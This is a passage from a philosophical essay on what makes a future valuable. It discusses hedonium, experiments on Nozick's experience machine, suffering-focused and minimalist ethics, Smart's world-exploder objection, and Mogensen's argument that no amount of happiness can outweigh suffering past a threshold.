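The argument is easy to put in symbols. Suppose a civilisation has *R* units of resources to spend on different kinds of experience. If it spends *r*₁ units on the first kind, and each unit yields *e*₁ of pleasure after subtracting any pain, that kind contributes *r*₁*e*₁. Adding up all the kinds gives

total pleasure = *r*₁*e*₁ + *r*₂*e*₂ + … ≤ *R* × *e*ₘₐₓ

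where *e*ₘₐₓ is the yield of the most efficient kind. The total reaches its maximum only when everything goes to experiences with that yield. If the best experience gives 100 units of pleasure per kilogram and a varied human life gives 1, every kilogram spent on human lives costs 99 units. Friendship and discovery survive only if they make pleasure cheaper to produce.

The result is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for the resources used. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, along with "dolorium" for the equivalent in pain. Repeated bliss, the third of the five imagined futures, is a universe of hedonium.

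A hedonist can avoid this result by changing the assumptions. The calculation counts the billionth copy of an experience as much as the first. A hedonist who thinks exact copies add nothing would want as many *different* blissful experiences as possible, while one who ranks futures by average pleasure would be satisfied with a single ecstatic mind. But neither change favours a civilisation like Yudkowsky's, because it still doesn't matter whether the experiences are about something real.

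It is also unclear what hedonium would be like, because nobody knows enough about how matter produces pleasure. LessWrong describes it as a uniform substance with limited consciousness, which assumes that the bliss requiring the fewest resources is simple. Perhaps intense pleasure needs a rich mind. If so, each unit of hedonium might contain an experience as rich as a symphony.

Fun theorists consider a future that only maximizes pleasure close to worthless. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* imagines a future that keeps all of our values except novelty, in which people replay one optimal experience for eternity. Hedonists reply that people find this horrible because they imagine watching it rather than experiencing it, and that someone listening to music they love also looks dull to an observer.

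Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, takes this reply seriously. He writes that hedonium would seem sublime from the inside, full of energy, laughter and love, and far beyond even that, whereas people who sneer at it tend to picture "a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip". Qualia Computing's *Hedonium* (2017), written by an enthusiast, adds that our brains are very good at hiding from us what peak experiences are like. If so, we are comparing lives we know from the inside with a bliss we can barely picture.

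The reply works well against objections based on disgust, but less well against someone who accepts that hedonium would feel wonderful and still thinks something is missing.

### The discovery pill and the experience machine

Yudkowsky is such a person. Some years before the 2007 essay, the futurist Greg Stock argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible, but he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be much more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and resolved never to take one.

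Both men accepted how good the pill would feel, but they disagreed about whether the joy of discovery has its full value when nobody has discovered anything. Yudkowsky thinks that full value requires both the joy and a real discovery, just as love requires a real person to love.

Nozick's experience machine takes away far more than the pill does, because it replaces a person's friends, work and surroundings. In the 1989 version, Nozick tried to remove the irrelevant reasons for refusing to plug in. Friendly, trustworthy aliens supply the machines, everyone else may use one too, and users can program some uncertainty into their experiences. For decades, philosophers treated most people's refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism.

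But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, the fact that most people value reality doesn't entail that reality is valuable. The better argument is that reality's value best explains why so many people care about it. Researchers can partly test this by changing the scenario, because other explanations, such as fear of the machine or a dislike of change, predict different answers.

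### What the experiments found

Dan Weijers, a philosopher at the University of Waikato, put the original scenario to 79 students, and only 16% said they would plug in. Many of those who refused did so for reasons unrelated to valuing reality. About a third of them seemed to ignore the rules of the thought experiment, such as by worrying that the machine would break. Some mentioned responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told readers to set these aside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, in which failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

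De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the scenario. Undergraduates with no background in philosophy imagined learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine. They could stay or return to reality. One group heard nothing about their real lives, another heard that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third heard that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of the first group chose reality, compared with 13% of the prison group and 50% of the millionaire group.

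De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People want to stay where they think they already are, whether that is the real world or a machine. If that is right, refusing Nozick's offer is no evidence that anyone values reality.

The results support a weaker conclusion. Each version had only 24 participants (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*), so a single student changes a result by about four percentage points, and a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. The prison version also reveals little about how much people value reality, since they would want to avoid prison even without a bias toward the status quo. The Monaco version is the best evidence for De Brigard, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But if people only wanted to keep what they had,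 nearly all the students who knew nothing about the outside world should have stayed in the machine, and more than half of them left.

Even the students who stayed in the machine may not have been biased, since leaving would mean losing every relationship they had known. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that wanting to keep familiar people and places is perfectly rational.

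Weijers had earlier tried to write a scenario that favoured neither side. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Weijers asked 82 participants which Boris should choose for the rest of his life, considering only his own good. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 54.5% chose the machine.

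That is about 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's original. Weijers tested intermediate scenarios to break down the increase. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and splitting Boris's past evenly between machine and reality for another 12. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers had argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse to plug in. On these later figures, splitting Boris's past, the change aimed most directly at that bias, produced less than a third of the increase.

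Rowland objects that Boris's life in the machine is also much more enjoyable. People could choose it for him and still think that reality matters, as long as they think pleasure matters more. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online to choose. This time 73 of them, or 90%, chose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

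Participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Rowland responds that they had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A deeper difficulty is that Boris's real life contained as much pleasure as the alternative. Buscicchi calls this the freebie problem. Even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose the real life, in case hedonism is false. So Rowland's result is good evidence that people don't feel certain that reality is worthless, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

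Weijers's 2018 surveys do involve a sacrifice, and they separate concern for reality from concern for relationships. The machine offered a far more enjoyable life, with enhanced versions of the user's favourite people. Of 140 Americans, 42% thought they should accept it for their own good. In another version, all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be permanently out of contact. Of the 101 people asked about this version, 68% thought they should accept.

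Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. This may be right, but it doesn't help hedonists much. The simulated friends were at least as pleasant as the real ones, so a hedonist should not care which kind they had. If a quarter of people change their minds depending on whether their real friends are still around, they seem to value *those* friends and not just the experience of friendship. (Some may have been thinking of their friends' feelings, although the question told them not to.)

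People are also more willing to take a pill than to enter a machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that the share of participants choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53% when they replaced the machine with an "experience pill", which changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world. As with Stock's pill, the feelings no longer fit what has happened.

These studies are about one person's life, whereas hedonium is a proposal for everyone. A 2021 study by K. Inglis came closer by describing a world in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure with no virtual reality. Only 5.3% of participants at a Chinese university said this was a good future that we should try to achieve. But the comparison with heroin encourages people to view the pleasure from outside, which Carlsmith warns about. Nobody seems to have asked the question using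 Carlsmith's description of the bliss.

### Complex values and simple futures

The best future could be simple even if human values are too complex to reduce to pleasure, as fun theorists often argue. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, illustrated this with an alien who has all the values of a typical human and one more, an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with bliss. While the alien lacks the power to do this, it behaves much like anyone else. Once it has enough power, it creates a very simple universe, even though its values are more complex than ours.

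Humans might resemble the alien more than they realise. Many of the things we want, such as close friends or a beautiful home, take few resources, and beyond some point more resources don't improve them. If only one or two of our values keep growing with the resources available, those values will determine what happens to most of the universe.

Suppose someone's ordinary values are worth at most 100 points in total, and one planet is enough to satisfy them fully. Hedonium is worth 1 point per planet. With a single planet, this person chooses an ordinary rich life, for 100 points instead of 1. With a billion planets and the same values, they keep one for ordinary life and turn the other 999,999,999 into hedonium.

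The example works because it *adds* the two kinds of value. If they multiply, so that pleasure counts only to the extent that it is varied and real, any amount of hedonium has zero value. Yudkowsky's view of discovery is closer to multiplication, since on his view joy without a discovery is missing an essential part. Wei Dai recognised that the argument depends on how values combine, and presented it as a possibility worth investigating, not as a case for hedonium. To reject hedonium, fun theorists need to not only list many things that people value, but also show that those values keep mattering at the largest scale or that pleasure is worth little without them.

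If values do add up, hedonists and fun theorists have an obvious compromise. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) considers converting the reachable universe into bliss except for a negligible region where minds would carry on their own civilisation. A hedonist would lose almost nothing, and neither would a fun theorist who thinks one flourishing planet is nearly as good as a billion. But a fun theorist who thinks a billion planets of science, love and adventure would be a billion times better than one would see the compromise as a nearly total loss.

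### Can positive experience alone measure a future?

A person can accept hedonism as an account of what makes a future good only if they accept that two futures are equally good whenever they feel the same from the inside. People in one future might love each other and understand their world, while each person in the other is alone and has false beliefs about everything. If a hedonist also adds up pleasure across minds, they must prefer hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, to any civilisation that produces less pleasure from the same resources.

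Carlsmith tells a story about Phoebe, a physicist close to a great discovery who has formally refused to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan kidnaps her, puts her in one anyway, and replaces her with an android that isn't conscious. Her family never notices the switch. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain. Hedonists have good reasons to oppose kidnapping as a practice, and those who aren't consequentialists can call Allan's act wrong whatever its results. But if the act has no other effects, hedonists have to say that it left the world better.

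Someone who says no must accept that a thing can make a life better without ever affecting how that life feels, and that a future can be better even though everyone in it is somewhat less happy. They also need some account of how much happiness the other goods are worth. Boris's case suggests that for many people these goods are worth less happiness than philosophers used to assume.

Rejecting hedonism still seems more plausible than accepting it. Yudkowsky could grant all of Stock's claims about how the pill would feel and still refuse it without confusion, and most people in Weijers's 2018 survey turned down a much more enjoyable life when it meant leaving their real friends behind. A hedonist can explain each of these reactions as a habit learned from ordinary life. But having to explain away so many of them counts against the view, and the undisputed fact that pleasure feels good does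 not outweigh this.

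## Suffering-focused views: a good future is free of suffering

The philosopher Karl Popper thought hedonists were wrong to put pleasure and pain on a single scale and subtract one from the other. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he wrote that human suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. He proposed that public policy should aim for the least amount of avoidable suffering for all rather than the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

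In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding support this asymmetry by looking at what people call an emergency. Starvation is an emergency, and it has victims if nobody relieves it. A person with a problem-free life who could be enjoying more intense pleasure is not in an emergency, however intense the pleasure would be, and nobody is a victim if it is never provided. This is a good reason to help the starving first, but it doesn't show that the pleasure is worthless, because things can be worth having even when nobody urgently needs them. For example, a symphony might make the world better even though its absence would not be an emergency.

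### From extra weight to no independent goods

Popper's remark leaves open how much more weight suffering should have than happiness. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord distinguishes four answers, listed below from weakest to strongest. *H* is the happiness in a future and *S* is the suffering.

- Extra weight: both count, but suffering counts for more. A future's value is *H* − *kS*, where *k* is greater than 1. If *k* is 10, it takes more than ten units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering.
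- Lexical threshold: both count, but beyond a certain degree of suffering, no amount of happiness can make up for it.
- Lexical priority: a future with less suffering is always better, and happiness only breaks ties. ("Lexical" refers to dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match.)
- Suffering alone: happiness doesn't count, so a future's value is −*S*.

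These answers rank the five imagined futures differently. The table compares the two rich futures with the empty one.

| View | Rich with some suffering, or empty? | Rich without suffering, or empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight | Depends on *k* and on how much of each there is | Rich is better |
| Lexical threshold | Empty is better, if the worst lives pass the threshold | Rich is better |
| Lexical priority | Empty is better | Rich is better |
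| Suffering alone | Empty is better | Equally good |

So most suffering-focused views are compatible with fun theory. Someone who gives suffering lexical priority can still think the rich future without suffering is the best of the five, and use Yudkowsky's laws to design it. Only people who give happiness no weight have to rank that future equal to an empty universe.

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius seems to have held a threshold view in the 1950s, since he thought that goods matter but cannot make up for some kinds of misery. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist have proposed giving suffering extra weight. Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism is about preferences instead of feelings. It holds that a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one is no better than never having had the preference. David Pearce, whom Ord reads as a threshold theorist, told Vinding in 2024 that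 happiness is real and positive but that morality is only about reducing suffering.

Some philosophers don't add up suffering across individuals. As Knutsson and Vinding explain, Richard Ryder gives absolute priority to whoever suffers most, no matter how many others suffer less. Ohlsson (1979) proposed a strict prohibition on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when doing so would mean someone else dies or suffers unbearably.

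Negative utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever one leads to the least suffering, is unpopular among philosophers. Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported it. The Center for Reducing Suffering pointed out in reply that Arrhenius and Bykvist place themselves in the "negative utilitarian family", and that J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian".

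### Calm in Buddhism and Epicurus

The idea that freedom from suffering is the highest good is much older than Popper. The eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Shantideva urged people to "dispel the pains of all", and many Buddhists understand suffering in terms of craving. Epicurus held that once all pain has gone, pleasure can vary but can't increase.

Ancient critics rejected Epicurus's view that the absence of pain is the greatest pleasure. The Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists, said that a life with neither pain nor anxiety was the condition of a corpse. Cicero thought it inconsistent to say both that pleasure is the goal of life and that we don't need it when we are not in pain.

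Voorhoeve (2022), in *The Pleasures of Tranquillity*, answers that a calm life has pleasures of its own. Calm people enjoy being free of their old fears and take pride in having overcome them. They feel secure and in control, and they can give their full attention to a conversation or a meal. On this reading, Epicurus valued calm because it is very pleasant, and an empty universe would have no one to enjoy it. Gloor instead stresses Epicurus's claim that we need pleasure only when its absence hurts. If that is right, someone who feels no such pain is missing nothing, and it is harder to say what an empty universe is missing.

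On either reading, Epicurean calm can require giving up things we strongly want. Voorhoeve strongly wants to live to see all his children reach their mid-twenties. He would be 70 by then, and he has about a 17% chance of dying first. If this risk disturbs his peace of mind and he can't change how he feels about it, then on the Epicurean view he should replace the desire with a safer one, such as that someone close to the children will look after them. An Epicurean should avoid deep commitment to risky projects for the same reason. Fun theorists, by contrast, want people to take on hard projects that matter to them, which usually means caring about things that can go wrong.

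### How tranquilism works

Gloor tries to make these old ideas precise with tranquilism, the view that a moment is perfect if and only if it contains no craving for change. A craving is a conscious need for the present experience to be different. It can begin with something absent, as when a smoker thinks of a cigarette, or with something present, such as a shoe that pinches. Stronger cravings are worse, and in the most extreme suffering a person may want the whole experience to end no matter what.

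Cravings are distinct from pain. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report that they feel pain but don't mind it. Gloor argues that if there is no reason to relieve such pain, then ordinary pain is bad because of the craving for it to stop. A hedonist could reply that pain nobody minds isn't unpleasant, and that only unpleasant feelings are bad, so the condition doesn't decide between the two theories.

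According to Gloor, an untroubled moment lacks nothing because the person having it doesn't notice anything missing. Someone enjoying a plate of potatoes might have gotten more pleasure from pizza, but if they aren't thinking about other food, the meal is fine to them as it is. Such moments are rarer than they seem, because what people call a neutral mood often includes slight boredom, discomfort or worry.

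This helps explain why pleasure attracts us so strongly. Intense pleasure fills our attention, so we stop noticing the pinching shoe, the boredom and the worry. Thinking about a pleasure can also create a new craving, which we then want to get rid of. Gloor observes that we can often get rid of a craving without getting what we craved. Someone at work who longs to be at the beach may start an enjoyable conversation with a colleague and forget the beach. People also escape headaches and worries by watching television or going to bed early.

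Sleep is a better test than the conversation, because the conversation replaces one pleasure with another. If all that mattered were ending the craving, a dreamless nap would be just as good as an afternoon at the beach, a claim many people would reject. Gloor acknowledges that people can interpret their own experience differently, and that those who rarely have strong cravings may find tranquilism less convincing.

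### Staying in bed and sailing round the world

One of Gloor's own cases tests the theory more directly. It is three in the morning, and you are half asleep in a warm bed with nothing bothering you. You learn that a one-minute walk through the cold would bring you the most intense pleasure of your life. The pleasure would last two hours, and you would remember none of it the next day. If only your own pleasure and pain are at stake, hedonists have to say that staying in bed is a serious mistake. Gloor thinks staying is perfectly acceptable, because you have no craving that the pleasure would satisfy and so lose nothing by missing it.

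Many people would probably agree that staying in bed is fine, but the cold walk and the lost memories make the offer less attractive, and a choice can be acceptable without being the best one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes a case in which the pleasure has no such drawbacks. A thousand Buddhist monks are meditating in flawless contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them. You can't save them, but you can press a button to release a harmless gas that will fill their last minutes with euphoria. The essay suggests that pressing it seems nice but not important. By contrast, turning the mild pain of a thousand people into agony would obviously be terrible.

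This contrast suggests that relieving suffering matters more than heightening happiness. It is weaker evidence for tranquilism, which implies that the euphoria is worth nothing. If pressing the button is even slightly nice, the monks' experience could still get better. They may also be very happy already, since Gloor accepts that deep calm can feel very positive. In that case a hedonist can explain why the gas would add so little.

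A longing for adventure, such as wanting to sail round the world, raises a different problem. If someone lies awake craving the sea, tranquilists think the craving is bad for them, and that a good distraction would cure it as well as a voyage would. But someone might want the voyage calmly, because they have thought about what kind of life to lead. Gloor calls this a reflection-based desire. It needn't involve any craving, and giving it up can leave a person with a comfortable life that isn't the one they wanted.

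Tranquilism can't account for what is wrong with that life, because it evaluates moments one at a time. Gloor doesn't mean it to be a complete theory of value and allows that achieving goals may matter too. He also argues that the great moments of a life, such as holding a newborn child, get much of their appeal from their place in a person's history, and would lose a good deal of it if they rested on false memories. Yudkowsky would agree, but he concludes that good futures need real achievements, while Gloor concludes that the joy of such moments, considered purely as an experience, is no better than contentment.

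If achieving a goal is good in itself, the sailor's voyage adds value, and a future full of such voyages could be better than an empty one. If Fehige is right that goals matter only when they are frustrated, the voyage just prevents a frustration, and it would have been equally good if the sailor had never wanted to go or had never existed.

### Friendship and discovery without independent goods

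Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, argues that people who accept this last conclusion can still value most of what makes life worthwhile. Minimalists disagree about which things are bad, such as cravings, pain, frustrated preferences or unmet needs, but they agree that less of what is bad is better. Everything else can have relational value, which depends on how much it reduces those bads. Vaccines have this kind of value, and people don't consider them less valuable because of it.

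Ajantaival separates what a life contains from the role it plays for others. On a minimalist view, a life's contents can be no better than flawless, but its role can be enormously positive. On Fehige's theory, a one-year life with no frustrated preferences is better than a hundred-year life with just one, if neither life affects anyone else. That sounds absurd, but in the real world the longer life would usually be far more valuable, because the person would have a century to help others.

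Most parts of fun theory can have relational value. Hard challenges teach skills that people will need when something goes wrong. Discoveries lead to medicines, and learning new things keeps boredom away. Friends protect each other from loneliness and look after each other when they are ill. People who run their own lives don't suffer under someone else's control, and people who understand the real world can see trouble coming. Even play gives tired people the energy to go on helping. Ajantaival adds that we don't need to work out these benefits every time, and that we usually do well to treat friendship and curiosity as if they were good in themselves.

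This explains well why a person who cares only about suffering should want a rich human life today, but it works less well for the futures that fun theory is about. In Bostrom's solved world, illness and loneliness are already gone. Discovery might still matter as insurance against their return, but once people were sure that suffering could never come back, they could give up science, friendship and play, and on this view the future would be no worse. A minimalist therefore has to answer "nothing" when fun theorists ask what is worth doing once there are no more problems to solve.

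Minimalists who count only experiences also can't explain what is wrong with Peer, the character who carves table legs in *Permutation City*. Peer doesn't suffer from the lack of novelty, so on their view he is as well off as anyone can be. They would have to say that changing people so that they never get bored is just as good as giving them something interesting to do.

Other minimalists care about more than experiences. In a book that collects these essays, Ajantaival (2024) discusses views on which a ruined life project or a loss of autonomy can be bad for someone who never feels it. These views can explain why it is bad to deceive a person who wants to live in the real world. But they give no reason to create people who want to make real discoveries and succeed, because a universe without such people contains no ruined projects.

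Ajantaival suspects that we think otherwise because we find it hard to picture a life with no effects on anyone else. We can correct for this by imagining that we create a sealed box that will never affect anything outside it. Minimalists think the box can't improve the world, whatever is inside. But suppose it contains the rich civilisation without suffering, with all its friendships and discoveries. Many people will still think that creating it would be much better than creating an empty box. They may be misled by habits learned in a world where lives affect each other. As with the hedonist's explanation of friendship, though, that possibility doesn't show that they are wrong.

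Ord presses the objection with the example of a utopia full of love, excitement and joy, with no suffering, that is about to change. Afterwards, its inhabitants' only pleasures will be mild ones, from background music and potatoes. You can prevent the change, but if only suffering counts, you have no reason to. The Center on Long-Term Risk responds to similar worries by saying that a world of mere contentment looks dull only from outside, and that people living in it would find it perfect. This may be true if they forget what they had. If they remember, many will surely long for it, and then even a tranquilist should prevent the change. But it seems strange that the loss should matter only because people might miss what they had. The inhabitants know their lives from the inside, and they could reasonably say that forgetting those lives would make the loss worse.

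### Is an empty universe as good as any other?

If nothing is independently good, no future can be better than an empty one, and any future with even slight suffering is worse. Thomas Hurka imagines a choice between creating nothing and creating a world in which billions of people are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache. He thinks it would be absurd to create nothing. The same objection applies to views that give suffering lexical priority, because on those views happiness matters only when choosing between futures with equal suffering.

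Tranquilists reach this conclusion only with an extra assumption. The definition of tranquilism covers only moments of experience. Gloor extends it by reasoning that if something is a problem only when someone experiences it as one, an absence of experience can't be a problem. A tranquilist could reject this step and say that calm experiences are good and an empty universe is neutral. But then calm would be an independent good, and it would be natural to want more of it, which minimalists deny.

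Knutsson and Vinding accept the conclusion and try to make it less strange. They ask us to picture empty space, where they see nothing wasted, missing or in need of change. They compare lives as more or less flawed rather than good or bad, so a life with no flaws can't be improved. They are right that an empty universe contains nobody with a complaint, but the same is true of a universe full of contented blobs, a future that fun theorists reject.

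Ajantaival notes, however, that minimalists consider all populations of completely untroubled people equally perfect, whatever their size, so they don't have to make an empty universe their ideal. To them, a peaceful paradise is just as good, and far more people would be willing to work towards it. This answers the charge that minimalists want everyone gone. But Hurka's objection remains, and a minimalist who had to choose between the paradise and the empty universe could pick either.

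### The benevolent world-exploder

Critics usually put the objection in terms of killing. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) replied to Popper by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. A ruler whose only duty was to minimise suffering would have to use it, because people would otherwise certainly suffer before dying of other causes. Smart thought using it would plainly be wicked.

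He found similar problems on a smaller scale. On this view, a painless murder would benefit the victim, and even a painful one might, since most people's future toothaches and illnesses would cause more misery than a quick stabbing. The grief of relatives would count against the murder, but they would have no good reason to grieve. The state could license murders to prevent social chaos.

Popper had also proposed tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, so he could have called the ruler a tyrant. Smart answered that these principles rest on consequences, because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and there is no long run after the weapon has gone off. Popper later said that he meant his principles only as rules of thumb for public policy. In *Negative utilitarianism*, Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, agreed that it would be uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian.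 The argument still works against anyone who accepts the theory, and Hedenius had already raised it against his own views in 1955.

The simplest response is to keep the ranking of outcomes but reject the ruler's duty, which follows from that ranking only for consequentialists. People who believe in a right to life can think that an empty world would contain nothing bad and still hold that no one may create it by killing. Others count being killed as a harm in itself, or count the victims' frustrated preferences as harms, so they rank the empty world that the weapon produces below one that was always empty. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) bases a revised negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain so that it won't require us to end all sentient life.

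Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defends negative utilitarians who don't take any of these routes. He argues that ordinary utilitarians, who maximise happiness minus suffering, have an equally bad problem. Suppose the future of everyone on Earth would have a total wellbeing of 100. Someone can kill us all and replace us with other beings whose total, after subtracting the suffering caused by the killing, would be 101. If that is the best option available, ordinary utilitarians have to say it is right, even if our world is already a paradise without suffering. Dale Jamieson described a similar replacement argument in 1984, but philosophers have discussed it far less than Smart's weapon.

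Knutsson thinks killing is harder to defend on ordinary utilitarian grounds than on negative utilitarian ones. We accept some killing to prevent harm, such as putting down a badly injured animal or shooting someone who is about to attack a crowd, but we don't accept killing people to make room for happier ones. This argument is strong when the aim is to end terrible suffering. It is much weaker when a negative utilitarian would destroy a paradise to prevent one mild pain, because almost nobody would accept that as a reason for killing.

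If Knutsson is right, an ordinary utilitarian can't use Smart's argument to show that their own theory is better. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* says that Johan Gustafsson grants that many common objections also apply to ordinary utilitarianism, and looks for new ones that apply only to negative utilitarianism. The reply argues that his new cases have parallels for ordinary utilitarianism too. However, a fun theorist who believes in rights can reject both kinds of killing. Knutsson also limits his argument to killing and doesn't try to show that an empty world is as good as a happy one.

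### Pressing a button and acting in the real world

Ajantaival also defends minimalists who judge acts purely by their outcomes, but distinguishes the imaginary choice from the practical one. In the imaginary case, pressing a button makes the world vanish without fear, pain or side effects. We may recoil from this partly because we tend to favour whatever already exists, and to blame people more for what they do than for what they allow. To remove these biases, we can ask whether we would create the same world from nothing. If we wouldn't create a world in which some people are tortured while others enjoy themselves, perhaps we shouldn't be so sure that it would be worse for that world to vanish.

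Reversing the question this way helps minimalists when a world contains terrible suffering, but not in Hurka's example, since most people would gladly create a world with billions of ecstatic people and one toothache. The reversed question also leaves out anything that matters only once people exist, such as their plans and their right to go on living.

Nobody has such a button, and a real attempt to end all life would probably make things worse. Knutsson points out that if only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer, with nobody left to help them. If every sentient being on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Other civilisations might also spread through space and cause more suffering than ours would have. A violent plan would be very likely to fail, and Ajantaival warns that it would destroy the trust people need to prevent suffering together. Minimalists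 want to minimise expected suffering over all time, so they shouldn't take huge risks for a small chance of eliminating it. Ajantaival thinks that in practice they should be firmly committed to non-violence.

These are good reasons for a minimalist not to try to destroy the world, but nearly all of them depend on the attempt failing or on suffering continuing elsewhere, and in Smart's thought experiment the weapon is certain to work. Knutsson accepts that if killing everyone really would minimise suffering, negative utilitarians must call it right, even if they have trained themselves never to do it. Someone who thinks the victims' lives are good in themselves, or that people have a right not to be killed, can object to the ruler's plan without working out whether it would succeed.

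## Can happiness make up for suffering?

Someone who thinks that the victims of Smart's ruler have lives that are good in themselves still has to say how much suffering those good lives can make up for. People with an offsetting view think that enough of an independent good, such as pleasure, makes up for a bad, such as pain, even if the two go to different people. Their simplest rule for valuing a future extends the extra-weight formula from happiness and suffering to goods and bads of every kind:

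*V* = *G* − *kB*

Here *G* is the total good in the future, *B* is the total bad, and *k* is again the weight given to the bad.

In a future with a thousand happy people at +10 and one person in misery at −1,000, *G* is 10,000 and *B* is 1,000. For someone who weighs good and bad equally, *k* is 1 and the future is worth +9,000. At *k* = 10 it is worth 0, the same as an empty universe, and at *k* = 20 it is worth −10,000.

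However large *k* is, enough extra happiness will outweigh the suffering. At *k* = 20, another thousand happy people bring the total back to 0. At *k* = 1,000,000, it takes a hundred million happy people. No value of *k* can express a lexical threshold. Someone who thinks that a life at −1,000 lies beyond the threshold will rank this future below an empty one no matter how many happy people it contains. To represent that view, we would need two numbers for each future, one for suffering beyond the threshold and one for everything else. The second would count only when two futures were equal on the first.

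People who agree about *k* can still disagree about whether the future is worth having. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* calls *k* a person's N-ratio and distinguishes it from the E-ratio, the amount of bad the person expects for each unit of good. By the formula, the future is worth having if the product of the two ratios is less than 1. A person with *k* = 3 who expects one unit of suffering for every ten of happiness gets 0.3. Someone with the same *k* who expects five units for every ten gets 1.5 and would prefer an empty universe.

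### Torment for some, slight benefits for others

Anyone who adds up goods and bads with this formula has to accept what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, one population might have a billion people with splendid lives at +100. Another might have a billion people in torment at −100, plus an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, at +0.01. With *k* = 1, the second population is better once it has more than 20 trillion of the barely good lives. Giving suffering extra weight doesn't help much, since with *k* = 10 the number only rises to 110 trillion.

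Ajantaival discusses a variant called "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful", in which the benefits go to people who are already blissful. Suppose a trillion of them could each gain 0.2, but only if a billion new lives at −100 were created. The gains come to 200 billion and the losses to 100 billion, so at *k* = 1 the change is an improvement.

These cases are horrible largely because they add up tiny benefits. If a quadrillion *splendid* lives accompanied the billion terrible ones, many people would find the trade easier to accept, although both trades are improvements under the formula. So the cases may show only that trivial benefits don't add up to something momentous, and someone could believe that and still think great happiness makes up for great suffering.

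Ajantaival's "rollercoaster life" avoids this problem because nothing in it is trivial. It combines long periods of unbearable agony with slightly more bliss. If only the balance matters, this life is better than a completely untroubled life without pleasure. During the bliss, the person might be glad to have lived it, even though they would have given anything during the agony to make it stop. Defenders of offsetting trust the judgement made in bliss, while people who believe in a threshold trust the one made in agony. Nobody feels both at once, so it is hard to see who could settle the disagreement.

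Budolfson and Spears argue that every plausible axiology leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, so it can't count against any one of them. Ajantaival replies that minimalists avoid the original version because they think adding good lives never improves a future. But minimalists who simply add up discomforts face their own version, since they have to accept new lives of torment if this spares enough other people a slight discomfort. Ajantaival finds this less repugnant because the trade at least relieves other people's burdens.

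### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a lexical threshold from five premises, each of which looks plausible, without claiming that we should accept the result. Two of them, Completeness and Transitivity, are conditions that the 0-to-1 scale also needs, applied here to populations. With simpler names than Mogensen's, the others are:

- Separability: which of two populations is better doesn't depend on other people whom the choice leaves unaffected.
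- Severity: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
- Outweighing: however many excellent lives we add to a population, adding enough lives that aren't worth living along with them makes things worse. This holds even if those lives are only just below zero.

The proof first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose ten billion tortured lives are enough to satisfy Severity, but one tortured life is no worse than a million slightly bad ones. We could then replace each of the ten billion tortured lives, one at a time, with a million slightly bad ones. By Separability, no replacement would be an improvement. By Transitivity, the ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts Severity.

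Next, suppose we add any number of wonderful lives to any population. By Outweighing, if we also add enough slightly bad lives, perhaps a trillion, the whole addition is a change for the worse. But one tortured life is worse than that trillion, so adding it instead would be worse still. This is true however many wonderful lives we add, so no amount of happiness can make up for one tortured life.

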